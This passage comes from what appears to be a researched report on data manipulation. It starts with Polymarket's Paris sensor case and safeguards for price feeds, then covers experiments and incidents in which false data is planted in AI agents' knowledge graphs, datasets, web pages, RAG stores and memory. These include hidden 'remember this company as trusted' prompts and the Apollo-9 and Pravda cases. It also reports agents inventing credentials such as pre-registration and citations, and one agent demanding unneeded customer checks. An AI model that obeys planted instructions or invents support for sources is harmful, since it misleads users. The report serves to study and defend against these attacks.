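
The second case involved a temperature sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, which Polymarket reportedly used as its only source to settle bets on the day's temperature. On 6 April 2026 the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different readings. One user had bet on more than 21°C when most people expected 18°C, and made almost 30,000 euros, according to Euronews (2026). There was another spike on 15 April according to DL News, or 19 April according to Euronews. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting volume on the affected contracts was more than double the usual amount.

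Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering. According to DL News, it relied on sensor data and "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". This evidence is stronger than a coincidence between a reading and a bet, but a complaint is not a court's finding. NPR (2026) reported that meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause, the bettor had deleted the account, and the police investigation remained open. Stories that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter are speculation from online forums.

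In July 2026 France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, citing weak integrity (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). The following month Polymarket announced that it was challenging the block in court (24matins, 2026, *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer*). The regulator considers the platform's activity in France illegal, so its order does not establish whether anyone tampered with the sensor.

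### Averages, medians, limits and pauses

Designers of automated contracts can make a brief false value less profitable, but the same measures can delay a true one. A hypothetical token trades at 4 cents. An attacker could hold the price at 54 cents for five minutes, or the price could really fall to 2 cents and stay there.

| Safeguard | Price used during the attack | Price used after the real fall |
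|---|---|---|
| None | 54 cents | 2 cents at once |
| Average over the past hour | Up to 8.2 cents | 3.5 cents after 15 minutes, 2 cents after an hour |
| Median of five exchanges | 4 cents if the attacker moves two exchanges, 54 if three | 2 cents once three exchanges have fallen |
| Rises limited to 10 percent an hour | Up to 4.4 cents | 2 cents at once |
| Pause after a move of 20 percent | None until someone restarts the feed | None until someone restarts the feed |

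A time-averaged price weights each price by how long it lasted. In the example, the average reaches

(55 × 4 + 5 × 54) / 60 ≈ 8.2 cents.

An hourly average works well against a flash loan, because a price push within one transaction lasts almost no time. It works less well against an attacker who can keep the price up. If the attacker held the price at 54 cents for half an hour, the average would reach 29 cents, still more than seven times the honest price. The average also creates a risk because it lags behind real price changes. Fifteen minutes into the real fall, a contract that used the average would still lend against the token at 3.5 cents when the token was worth only 2.

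In August 2026, Polymarket adopted time-averaged prices for bets on seven cryptocurrencies to limit manipulation, according to *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026). Averaging could also protect a temperature bet. If a sensor read 4°C too high for twelve minutes, the average for that hour would rise by 0.8°C, but the day's maximum could rise by 4°C.

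Hernando-Veciana notes that MakerDAO, a lending platform, and Tellor, an oracle service, both use medians. But a median across several exchanges would probably not have protected Mango, because Eisenberg bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices. A median can also react late to real news that reaches a few exchanges first. In Paris, using readings from several weather stations would have made a single sensor much less useful to a cheat.

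A limit on price rises would have hampered the Mango trades more. With rises capped at 10 percent an hour, a feed would take more than 27 hours to go from 4 cents to 54. But if the token's value really doubled, the feed would take over seven hours to catch up, and the token's owners could not borrow against its full value until then. Hernando-Veciana describes a proposal to limit only rises in the value of collateral, and suggests that similar rules could guard against attackers who push prices down to trigger liquidations. Limiting falls has a more dangerous side effect, because in a real crash the contract would keep lending against collateral that had lost its value.

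Pausing a contract gives people time to investigate. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the pause stops. If it blocks repayments, borrowers cannot pay down their loans to avoid liquidation, and if it blocks liquidations, the collateral may lose more value before trading resumes. A borrower close to liquidation might move the price to trigger the pause. Someone must also have the authority to restart the contract, which brings back the human control that many users of automated finance want to avoid.

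### Speed, reversal and tracing compared with LIBOR

| Case | How quickly the harm occurred | What people could undo | What outsiders could trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Small changes over several years | Banks paid penalties years later, but the old fixes stood | Banks' submissions, but not the traders' requests |
| Mango Markets | Within about an hour | Eisenberg returned 67 million dollars | The trades and withdrawals on the blockchain |
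| Myrnohrad map | Overnight | The ISW corrected the map, but the payout stood | The edit and the bets, but not a link between them |
| Paris sensor | Minutes for each spike | Météo-France could repair the sensor, but that would not reverse a bet | The readings and the bets, but not who was at the sensor |

Unlike the LIBOR requests, Eisenberg's trades were visible and he defended them openly, so the legal dispute was over whether they were fraud. Public blockchain records are less useful when the data is altered outside the blockchain. They can show which account won a bet on the temperature in Paris, but they can't identify anyone who may have tampered with the thermometer.

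Mango's software accepted the new price because it had no rule to wait when a token's price rose more than tenfold in half an hour. Programmers can add such a rule, but they have to anticipate the kind of implausible value it should catch. An AI agent might notice an oddity that nobody had anticipated. For example, before paying out on a reading of 22°C in Paris, it could check a second weather station, provided it recognized that the first reading might be wrong.

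## Experiments that give AI agents false reference data

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents notice that a value they rely on is wrong. They plant a false value in a source, give an agent a task that depends on it, and usually compare the answer with the one the agent gives when the source is unaltered. The share of false answers ranges from almost zero to 100 percent, largely because the experiments differ in how the false value reaches the agent and what else the agent can consult.

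### False records in a code database

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tampered with a working knowledge graph of 42 million nodes that describes a large collection of software, including which functions call which others. The attack requires write access to the graph, which can be easy to get. In the system the researchers examined, AI tools connected through a shared database session that did not enforce individual users' permissions, so any logged-in user could change records.

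One test concerned SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Programs can prevent this by cleaning what users type. The researchers asked an agent whether part of the software had this protection. With the graph unaltered, the agent found no relevant records and replied that it could not confirm any protection. The researchers then added three records describing a chain of functions, one of which cleaned the input. No such function existed, but the agent now concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated". In a follow-up, the agent also searched the developers' work records and found no trace of the cleaning function. It kept its conclusion, explaining that those records don't cover every code change.

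The researchers asked nine models the question 30 times each: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Each model called a query tool that returned the same three false records for every query. The models accepted the false claim in 269 of the 270 trials, and the other trial timed out. The results matched when the researchers repeated the test with a live database, so the fixed reply does not explain the effect.

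The count of 269 includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that accepted the claim but added caveats. Without them the total is 263, or 98 percent, and the rate for that model is 80 percent.

The models accepted some false records in the graph more often than others. A record that listed an invented version of a software package as the latest release misled all nine models in all 270 trials. But when the graph presented insecure code as established practice, the three models tested accepted it in at most 20 percent of trials, because they identified the code as dangerous. Three models also never accepted a cleaning function with a suspicious name. When the name was reasonable but another detail was wrong, such as the file type, they accepted it in 15 to 32 percent of trials. A model might have no similar way to detect a plausible false number, such as a spending limit of 50,000 dollars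 instead of 10,000.

In the test most like changing a spending limit, the researchers altered an existing record instead of adding one. They edited the record of a database function so that the function appeared to have passed a security review, then described the record to three models. Each model accepted the edit in at least 97 percent of its answers, even when it saw the old version next to the new one. The models treated the change as ordinary maintenance, much as a payments clerk might assume that a higher limit reflected a new policy.

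### How wording and delivery change the result

In the nine-model test, the researchers asked each model to use the graph to find out whether the software prevented SQL injection, and instructed it to answer yes or no with a brief justification. When they instead asked three of the models for a general analysis of the function's security, the models accepted the false claim far less often. Pasting the records into the question as text also made a large difference for some models.

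| Model | Yes-or-no question, records from a tool | Open-ended question, records from a tool | Yes-or-no question, records pasted as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | Not tested | 0% |

The result of 269 out of 269 therefore applies to agents that answer a yes-or-no question by consulting a single source. It does not show that false records would mislead every agent conducting a general security review. On open-ended questions, the models tended to hedge instead of giving a verdict, so the low rates there do not show that they detected the tampering. An agent that must decide whether a payment needs approval cannot hedge, so its task is closer to the yes-or-no question, but the study did not test such a task. The study also did not compare the models with people,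 and a security analyst who saw only these records might have answered yes too.

GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim in all 30 trials with pasted text and accepted it in all 30 with a tool. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute this reversal to the delivery alone, arguing that models treat a tool's reply as an observed fact. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause, because the two versions also used different instructions and laid out the records differently. GPT-5.1's resistance to pasted text was also fragile. In another 20 trials, the researchers gave the function names a prefix marking them as part of a security test, and the model accepted the claim every time. If anything, that label should have made the model less likely to accept the claim.

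A test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 further complicates the explanation. Over 160 trials, the researchers varied the instructions, the description of the data, whether the records arrived in a user's message or a tool's reply, and whether they were in plain text or JSON, a structured format common in software. The model accepted the claim in every trial where the records came in a user's message or as JSON from a tool. When a tool returned plain text, acceptance ranged from 40 to 100 percent, depending on the other conditions. Delivery by tool therefore reduced acceptance in some conditions, and it could not have increased acceptance because the model always accepted the claim from a user's message.

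GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected pasted records but accepted them from a tool. A company that tests a model by pasting false data into a chat window may therefore conclude that the model is safe when an agent built on it is not.

### Altered research datasets

An attacker who cannot write to a company's database may still be able to publish data that the company's agents will find. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*Distributed Denial of Science*, 2026) tested what happens when someone alters a copy of a genuine research dataset and uploads it to a public repository. The attacker needs no access to the agent and does not know what its user will ask. To reproduce this lack of knowledge, one researcher altered the data while another independently wrote the research requests.

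The five topics were hiring discrimination, traffic stops in Philadelphia, fertility and immigration in Europe, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. The genuine records of traffic stops, for example, ended in mid-2018, but the altered copy included invented stops up to the end of 2024. Each altered dataset also had a description with arguments for the false conclusion. The researchers kept the altered datasets in private storage to avoid misleading the public, and gave the agents a search tool that listed them alongside public datasets.

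The researchers tested three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent received three versions of the research request for each topic, ranging from a neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. None of the requests mentioned the planted dataset. With two altered versions of each dataset and five repeats, there were 450 runs.

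Every run included a planted dataset, so the experiment had no control without one. The researchers compared two versions of the planted data that supported opposite conclusions. For example, one version of the traffic data showed police stopping Black drivers at a falling rate, while the other showed a rising rate. An agent's existing beliefs could favour at most one of these. The versions that contradicted the genuine finding misled the agents at least partly in 60.4 percent of runs, and the versions that exaggerated it did so in 58.2 percent. These similar rates make it unlikely that the agents were only reporting what they already believed.

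The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84.22 percent of runs. They reported false findings from it without a caveat in 49.56 percent of runs. In another 9.78 percent, they reported false findings but raised a caveat or noticed an error. They flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6 percent), and in 23 of those they attributed it to a mistake instead of deliberate manipulation.

| Agent | False findings without a caveat | Problem flagged |
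|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The scoring counted false statistics as well as false conclusions, so the share of reports whose overall conclusion was false may be somewhat lower than 49.56 percent.

Codex avoided reporting false findings without caveats in 103 of its 150 runs but flagged a problem in only 17, so detection explains little of its better record. More critical requests reduced false conclusions, from 61.3 percent of runs with the shortest request to 26.7 percent with the most critical one, but did not make agents reliably better at noticing the manipulation. Agents instead downloaded the altered dataset less often, in 76.7 percent of runs rather than 90.7 percent, and were more likely to drop it during the analysis. They sometimes dropped it because it lacked peer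 review, but more often because it did not suit the method the user had requested. An attacker could probably overcome much of this resistance by making the dataset easier to find and better suited to common methods.

Results also varied by topic, from 35.6 percent for self-driving cars to 68.9 percent for AI and motivation. The more detailed requests about self-driving cars warned that companies and government agencies report accidents differently, which may have made the agents more careful. Research on AI and motivation is new and disputed, so the agents may have known too little to challenge a false result.

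The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reports, and a researcher who checked a tenth of them agreed closely with its judgements. A more serious limitation is that the researchers told the agents to use the special search tool before searching the wider internet. Fewer agents might find a planted dataset without this instruction, although spot checks showed that agents still looked for datasets. All five topics were also contested social questions. An agent might be harder to mislead about a well-established fact in physics, or its user might be less able to notice an error.

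### How agents came to distrust the genuine data

Gyevnár and colleagues found that an agent with both the genuine dataset and the altered copy sometimes questioned the genuine one and accepted the copy. A second source therefore does not always help an agent detect false data, although economists exposed Argentina's false inflation figures by comparing them with an independent index.

The descriptions that came with the altered data help explain this. In the motivation study, for instance, the false description criticised the methods behind the genuine dataset and claimed that the altered copy improved on them. Agents repeated such criticisms as reasons to prefer the altered copy.

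Agents also gave the altered data credentials it did not have. One wrote that the dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning that its researchers had published their plan before collecting data, although this was not in the description. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper had cited the altered dataset, when the paper had cited only the genuine one. Agents often explained surprising results by combining real research with claims from the false description, so a reader who checked the references would find that some were genuine. These observations come from individual runs, and the study does not report how common such behavior was.

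### Planted web pages

A search agent may encounter false pages as well as false datasets. Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents, tested this in *Poisoning the Well* with two openly downloadable OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The test used 641 difficult questions that require several searches. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer that another AI model had given and generated a page supporting it. One page stated that Google, rather than Facebook, had bought Instagram.

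In the first test, the researchers placed the false page directly in the agents' search results. About 80 percent of the answers then exactly matched the one on the false page, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The agents also made fewer searches and reported more confidence. They often looked for support for the false page, failed to find any and gave its answer anyway.

In the second test, the agents had to find the pages among more than 100,000 genuine documents, as they might if an attacker had published the pages online. The larger model returned the planted answer to 22.9 percent of questions. When the researchers instead wrote three less specific pages for each question, the rate was 18.5 percent. An attacker could therefore mislead the agent without knowing exactly what its user would ask.

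With a clean collection of documents, the larger model answered only 21.9 percent of the questions correctly. The planted answers were mistakes that other models had already made, so this model might have given some of them without seeing a false page. This problem affects the fall in accuracy less. With the more specific pages, accuracy fell by more than half, to 9.0 percent. An agent answering easier questions might resist the false pages by drawing on its own knowledge.

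### Claims an agent cannot check

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied agents that analyse software vulnerabilities. They gave the agents false write-ups styled like those that security researchers publish online. The assumed attacker can publish such a write-up but has no access to the agent. In some tests, they gave the agent the write-up directly, and in others they put it into a private copy of the agent's document collection. Where necessary, they removed correct documents that would have contradicted it.

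Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all three false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities, which served as a control, but accepted seven of eight about vulnerabilities made public after its training data ended. An earlier model had accepted the eighth as well, but Claude Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of the software to reject it. Two other developers' models, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, accepted every false claim in nine training exercises that had no correct competing documents.

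Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what an agent can use to check a claim. Agents rejected claims that the program's own code contradicted. If the code did not settle whether a claim was true, the agent's answer depended on what the model had learned in training, so newer models did better. If neither the code nor training could settle it, as with claims about how outside software behaves when it runs, agents accepted the claim. However, the researchers sorted the real vulnerabilities into these three groups partly based on which claims the agent had accepted, so the pattern still needs a test in which someone assigns the groups beforehand.

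If the explanation is right, agents will find it hard to detect false values in many kinds of reference data by reasoning alone. For example, an agent cannot work out a company's approval limit from an invoice, and its model cannot have learned a limit that the company set last week.

### Altered values in building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on British building guidance, is the most direct test of altered thresholds. It used official documents that specify values such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The system it tested combined LightRAG, open-source software that retrieves passages of text and builds a knowledge graph from them, with a DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, which wrote the answers. The system only answered questions, so the thesis does not show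 what an agent would have done with the false values.

The attacker in this test can add documents but cannot edit those already in the collection. The test used 150 questions, most of them about numbers, and added passages that gave a false value for each. An answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it contained the false value and none of the correct ones. None of the 450 answers from the clean collection met this standard.

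With five false passages per question, the attack succeeded in at least two of three attempts for 33 of the 150 questions (22 percent). The correct value was missing from about 60 percent of answers, so the false passages often kept the correct value out of an answer without getting the attacker's value into it. With one false passage per question, the success rate was 16.0 percent for one half of the questions and 10.7 percent for the other.

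Even when there was only one false passage per question, the system cited it in every answer. Adding more therefore helped by changing the balance of evidence, not by making false passages easier to find. They made up about 22 percent of the references in an answer with one per question, and about 42 percent with five. The genuine passages were usually still among the references, which may explain why most attacks failed.

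He also tested whether it was easier to weaken a safety rule or to make it stricter. He created both versions for 127 questions, and each succeeded 18.1 percent of the time, so the system was no better at resisting the changes that would have made a building more dangerous.

A second attack, meant to corrupt the links in the knowledge graph, worked less well than expected. It succeeded for only 22 of the 150 questions.

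Fake amendment notices seemed more persuasive than bare contradictions, though He tested only three cases, too few to estimate a success rate. In each case, He added a passage from an invented 2026 amendment that changed a single value. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that the amendment had replaced the original rule. For example, the system gave the genuine stair width of 800 millimetres as the old requirement and 900 as the current one. Under the strict scoring, none of these answers counted as a success for the attacker because they still mentioned the genuine value, but a builder who followed them would have used the false one.

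Accuracy was 21.6 percentage points lower with the poisoned collection than with the clean one, but the share of answers that used firm words such as "must" without hedging was only 4.3 points lower. The tone of the answers therefore gave readers little warning that more of them were wrong.

The 22 percent success rate may understate the risk from someone who can edit the source. The attacker in He's experiment left the genuine value in place, so the system could still choose it. If someone overwrites the only record of a threshold, a system that consults that record has nothing to compare the false value with.

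### Definitions, clinical rules and policy limits

There is little direct evidence on the effects of altering other definitions and limits. Companies often record what their business terms mean in a shared document or program known as a semantic layer. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) gives the example of a rule that defines revenue as online sales excluding cancelled orders. If someone deleted that exclusion, every revenue figure an agent calculated could be too high, even though each sale in the database was recorded correctly. The study compares how models perform with and without such definitions but does not test altered ones.

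In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) came closer to testing this by controlling tools' replies to give data-analysis agents false numbers, labels, search results and descriptions of how tables were organised. They paired each run with false replies with a clean run on the same data. In 118 tasks using a GPT model, false replies reduced the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the setup. Repeating a query helped when the tool gave a false reply only once. When the tool kept giving false replies, agents sometimes checked the result and still adopted the wrong answer. An altered shared definition would act like a repeated false reply, because the agent would find the same definition each time it looked.

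*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests a store of 60 policy rules for controlling military drones and ground robots. The attacker can add rules and knows how the search software measures similarity. A single false rule was among the three rules retrieved for 17 of 20 commands. The system used Llama 3.2, but the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever a false rule reached the model, so the result doesn't show how often a false rule would change a decision.

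Medical cut-offs are an obvious target for further tests. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from British clinical guidelines, and warns that the system would "faithfully present" any error in a guideline. The paper lists this as a limitation but did not measure it. During the evaluation, however, an AI model misread which patients needed a certain thyroid test because of how a sentence was indented, so a model can misread a rule even if nobody has altered it.

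An outdated rule can have the same effect as a false one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked customers' identities at a financial firm. The firm had relaxed its policy, but the new version was still awaiting approval in the agent's document store, so the agent kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal auditors found the problem after the system's own monitoring missed it. This was a single firm and no attacker was involved, but the case shows an agent consistently applying a wrong rule in real work.

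### Tests on newer models

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested four models released after many of these experiments: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. When given corrupted search results for a set of factual questions, each model adopted the false information about half the time.

Adopting a search tool's answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the tool is meant to provide information the model lacks. The researchers therefore checked whether models could answer correctly without a tool. In one comparison, models did so for 85.2 to 93.6 percent of questions. They adopted corrupted replies on 49.1 to 60.2 percent of the questions they had answered correctly, so the false replies displaced knowledge the models already had. Models also adopted some replies that were unrelated to the question or gave a number far from the true one. Larger models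 were generally harder to mislead, but not with every tool.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) used a similar comparison to separate the value of a tool from the effect of false information. Agents worked on the same tasks with accurate, misleading or no useful replies from the tool. Accurate replies helped, but agents that received misleading replies throughout a task could do worse than those that received no useful replies. A corrupted source can therefore be worse than no source when a model can already answer the question.

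These results suggest that the 2026 models still have this weakness, although the two studies tested false tool replies, not altered company records. None of the experiments described here included the flagship models that the leading American developers released in autumn 2026.

### Why the success rates differ

The highest rates come from tests in which the agent had no good way to check the false information.

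| Experiment | What the agent could compare the false data with | Share misled |
|---|---|---|
| Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, yes-or-no question | Nothing in the main test | 100% |
| Park and colleagues, recent vulnerabilities | Its own limited knowledge | 7 of 8 claims |
| Salesforce, page placed in search results | Other search results | About 80% |
| Gyevnár and colleagues | Genuine datasets and published research, if it found them | 49.56% |
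| Salesforce, page among 100,000 documents | The rest of the collection | 22.9% |
| He, five false passages | The genuine rule, usually retrieved as well | 22% |

This comparison is rough because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. Some rates are also lower because agents never found the false data. In Salesforce's tests, for example, the same kind of page was far more effective when the researchers guaranteed that the agent would see it.

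Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues provide better evidence by changing only what the agent could consult. In a small test of three models, they added a tool that searched the actual source code, which lacked the invented function, and acceptance of the false claim fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 25 percent. The source code clearly contradicted the claim. But an agent comparing two research datasets may see only two plausible sets of numbers, and the false one may come with a detailed argument against the other.

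## Evidence of poisoned sources in AI systems already in use

In the experiments, researchers planted the false data and often made sure the agents would find it. Among reports on systems already in use, some record attempts to corrupt an AI system's sources or memory, and others document false answers the system then gave. None of these reports establishes harm, which would require showing that someone acted on a false answer and suffered for it.

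### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to write recommendations into the notes that AI assistants save for later conversations. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saved the second instruction might still favour the company weeks later.

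Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software made such buttons easy to add to a website.

Most of the prompts that Microsoft published instruct the assistant to treat a company as an authority. The most aggressive ones also plant claims by instructing it to remember a full marketing text about a product's features.

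Microsoft's count is evidence of attempts. It covers distinct prompts, not emails, clicks, saved notes or altered recommendations, so a prompt sent to a million people counts once. The count also misses buttons whose links nobody emailed. Microsoft did not publish how many links it examined, so readers can't calculate a rate. It reported that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its story of a finance chief who spends millions on a planted recommendation is hypothetical. Each planted note affects only one user's assistant.

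### The Pravda audits

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that repost material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The sites copy from the same outlets, so they are not independent sources. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), the French government's disinformation watchdog exposed the network in 2024 and attributed it to TigerWeb, a company based in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in 2025.

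NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, audited ten chatbots in March 2025 for false claims spread by the Russian propaganda network Pravda. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard concluded that the network aimed to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. NewsGuard had traced 207 false claims to the network and asked the chatbots about 15 of them, according to The Daily Declaration (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 percent of cases, gave no answer in 18.22 percent and refuted the claim in the rest.

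NewsGuard's audits use three kinds of prompt, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The 33.55 percent figure is therefore a failure rate on questions about known falsehoods, some of them designed to make the chatbot fail, and not the share of all chatbot answers that contain Russian propaganda. The audit also had no answers from before the network published its claims, so it could not show that the network had changed the chatbots' answers.

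### Flooding or a shortage of reliable sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search mostly returns poor ones. If chatbots cite Pravda sites only on such topics, the main problem may be a lack of better sources.

On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in response to narrowly worded prompts:

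| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

This supports the view that chatbots turn to Pravda sites when they find little else. But it doesn't explain why NewsGuard's failure rate was much higher, because ten of the 13 prompts used by Alyukov and colleagues were narrow too. Even if all 21 false answers came from those ten prompts, the rate would be only 6.6 percent. The two studies tested different chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, publishing neither its full prompts nor its scoring rules, and counting some claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

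Only four of the 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site used the link to support a false claim, so most of the 21 false answers had no such link. Copilot produced almost all the citations, while Gemini produced about two-thirds of the false answers. Some of the false claims may have come from other websites or from training data, or the models may have made them up.

The two explanations are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful manipulation would produce Pravda citations on all kinds of topics. But publishing articles in bulk should have the most influence on topics that the fewest other sources cover. They also doubt that the network deliberately targets data voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network that publishes millions of articles can still fill many voids without targeting them. In *AI and Data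 Voids*, NewsGuard researcher Sadeghi (2025) accepts that chatbots do well on widely covered events and fail where credible coverage is thin. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the network intends to influence AI systems and how often ordinary users ask questions that expose them to its claims.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

Later audits found failure rates both lower and much higher than NewsGuard's. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. In mid-July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each story. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

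NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary web searches. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first-page search links did, but the AI summaries above those links did so more often. An audit that tests only chatbots cannot show whether AI has made users more or less likely to encounter a falsehood.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) published the newest audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, in October 2026. Its researchers chose questions on topics where they had shown that a data void existed. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent of its 128. These rates fit the explanation that Alyukov and colleagues proposed, but they include contested claims as well as proven falsehoods.

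| Audit | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 falsehoods spread by the Pravda network | 33.55% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three widely debunked ones | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent stories spread by three governments or their allies | About a quarter failed to debunk the story clearly |
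| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with a data void | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |

The think tank Demos studied a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Miller (2026), who co-wrote the study, summarises it in *AI Manipulation*. Of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6 percent served the operation's aim, and another 30.9 percent discussed its claims without warning readers about the source. The models cited its material through 437 different links, many of which made one source look like several. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) adds that 52 percent of the answers directly refuted the claims.

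Miller argues that the operation set up its pages for AI systems to read, partly because 98 percent of the pages the researchers checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence of intent, since many ordinary websites do not restrict crawlers either. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that the models repeated false stories in about one answer in six, but objects that the questions were leading and that the study did not show Russia had rigged the sites for AI.

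Some widely quoted figures count sources instead of false claims. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 percent of answers about global conflicts. According to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026), the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and three supplied full summaries. Because the group had asked for this content, the summaries raise a question about sanctions but do not show that anyone had manipulated the answers.

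### A fitness tracker that did not exist

The best-documented commercial case was a demonstration by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. A marketing insider invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9 and used special software to produce more than ten false articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly, according to Caixin Global (2026). One chatbot described the wristband as having "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes that CCTV broadcast the results on 15 March 2026 without naming the chatbots.

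The demonstration is unusually clear evidence that the articles caused the chatbots' answers. No chatbot could have had information about the Apollo-9 before the articles appeared, since the product did not exist. The Apollo-9 was also an extreme data void, because there were no genuine reviews to contradict the false ones. Articles promoting a false claim about a well-known brand would have to compete with years of other coverage.

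According to China Media Project (2026), the insider acted at CCTV's request but used software that was openly on sale. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reported that the investigation also found companies mass-producing promotional articles to influence AI answers. These articles are evidence of real commercial attempts, but the measured change in answers comes from the staged example, which involved a wristband that was never sold, so no shopper could have lost money on it.

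In June 2026, pranksters with no product to promote did something similar. Members of a Reddit group dedicated to misleading AI systems posted stories that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search feature reported the deaths as fact. The group has 46,000 followers, according to Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, documents the false answer but no resulting harm.

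### A scenario reported as an attack

The security company Forcepoint has described how a false fact could persist in an agent's memory. In a scenario from Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a travel assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. The assistant saves this claim, and a month later it recommends the fake company to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

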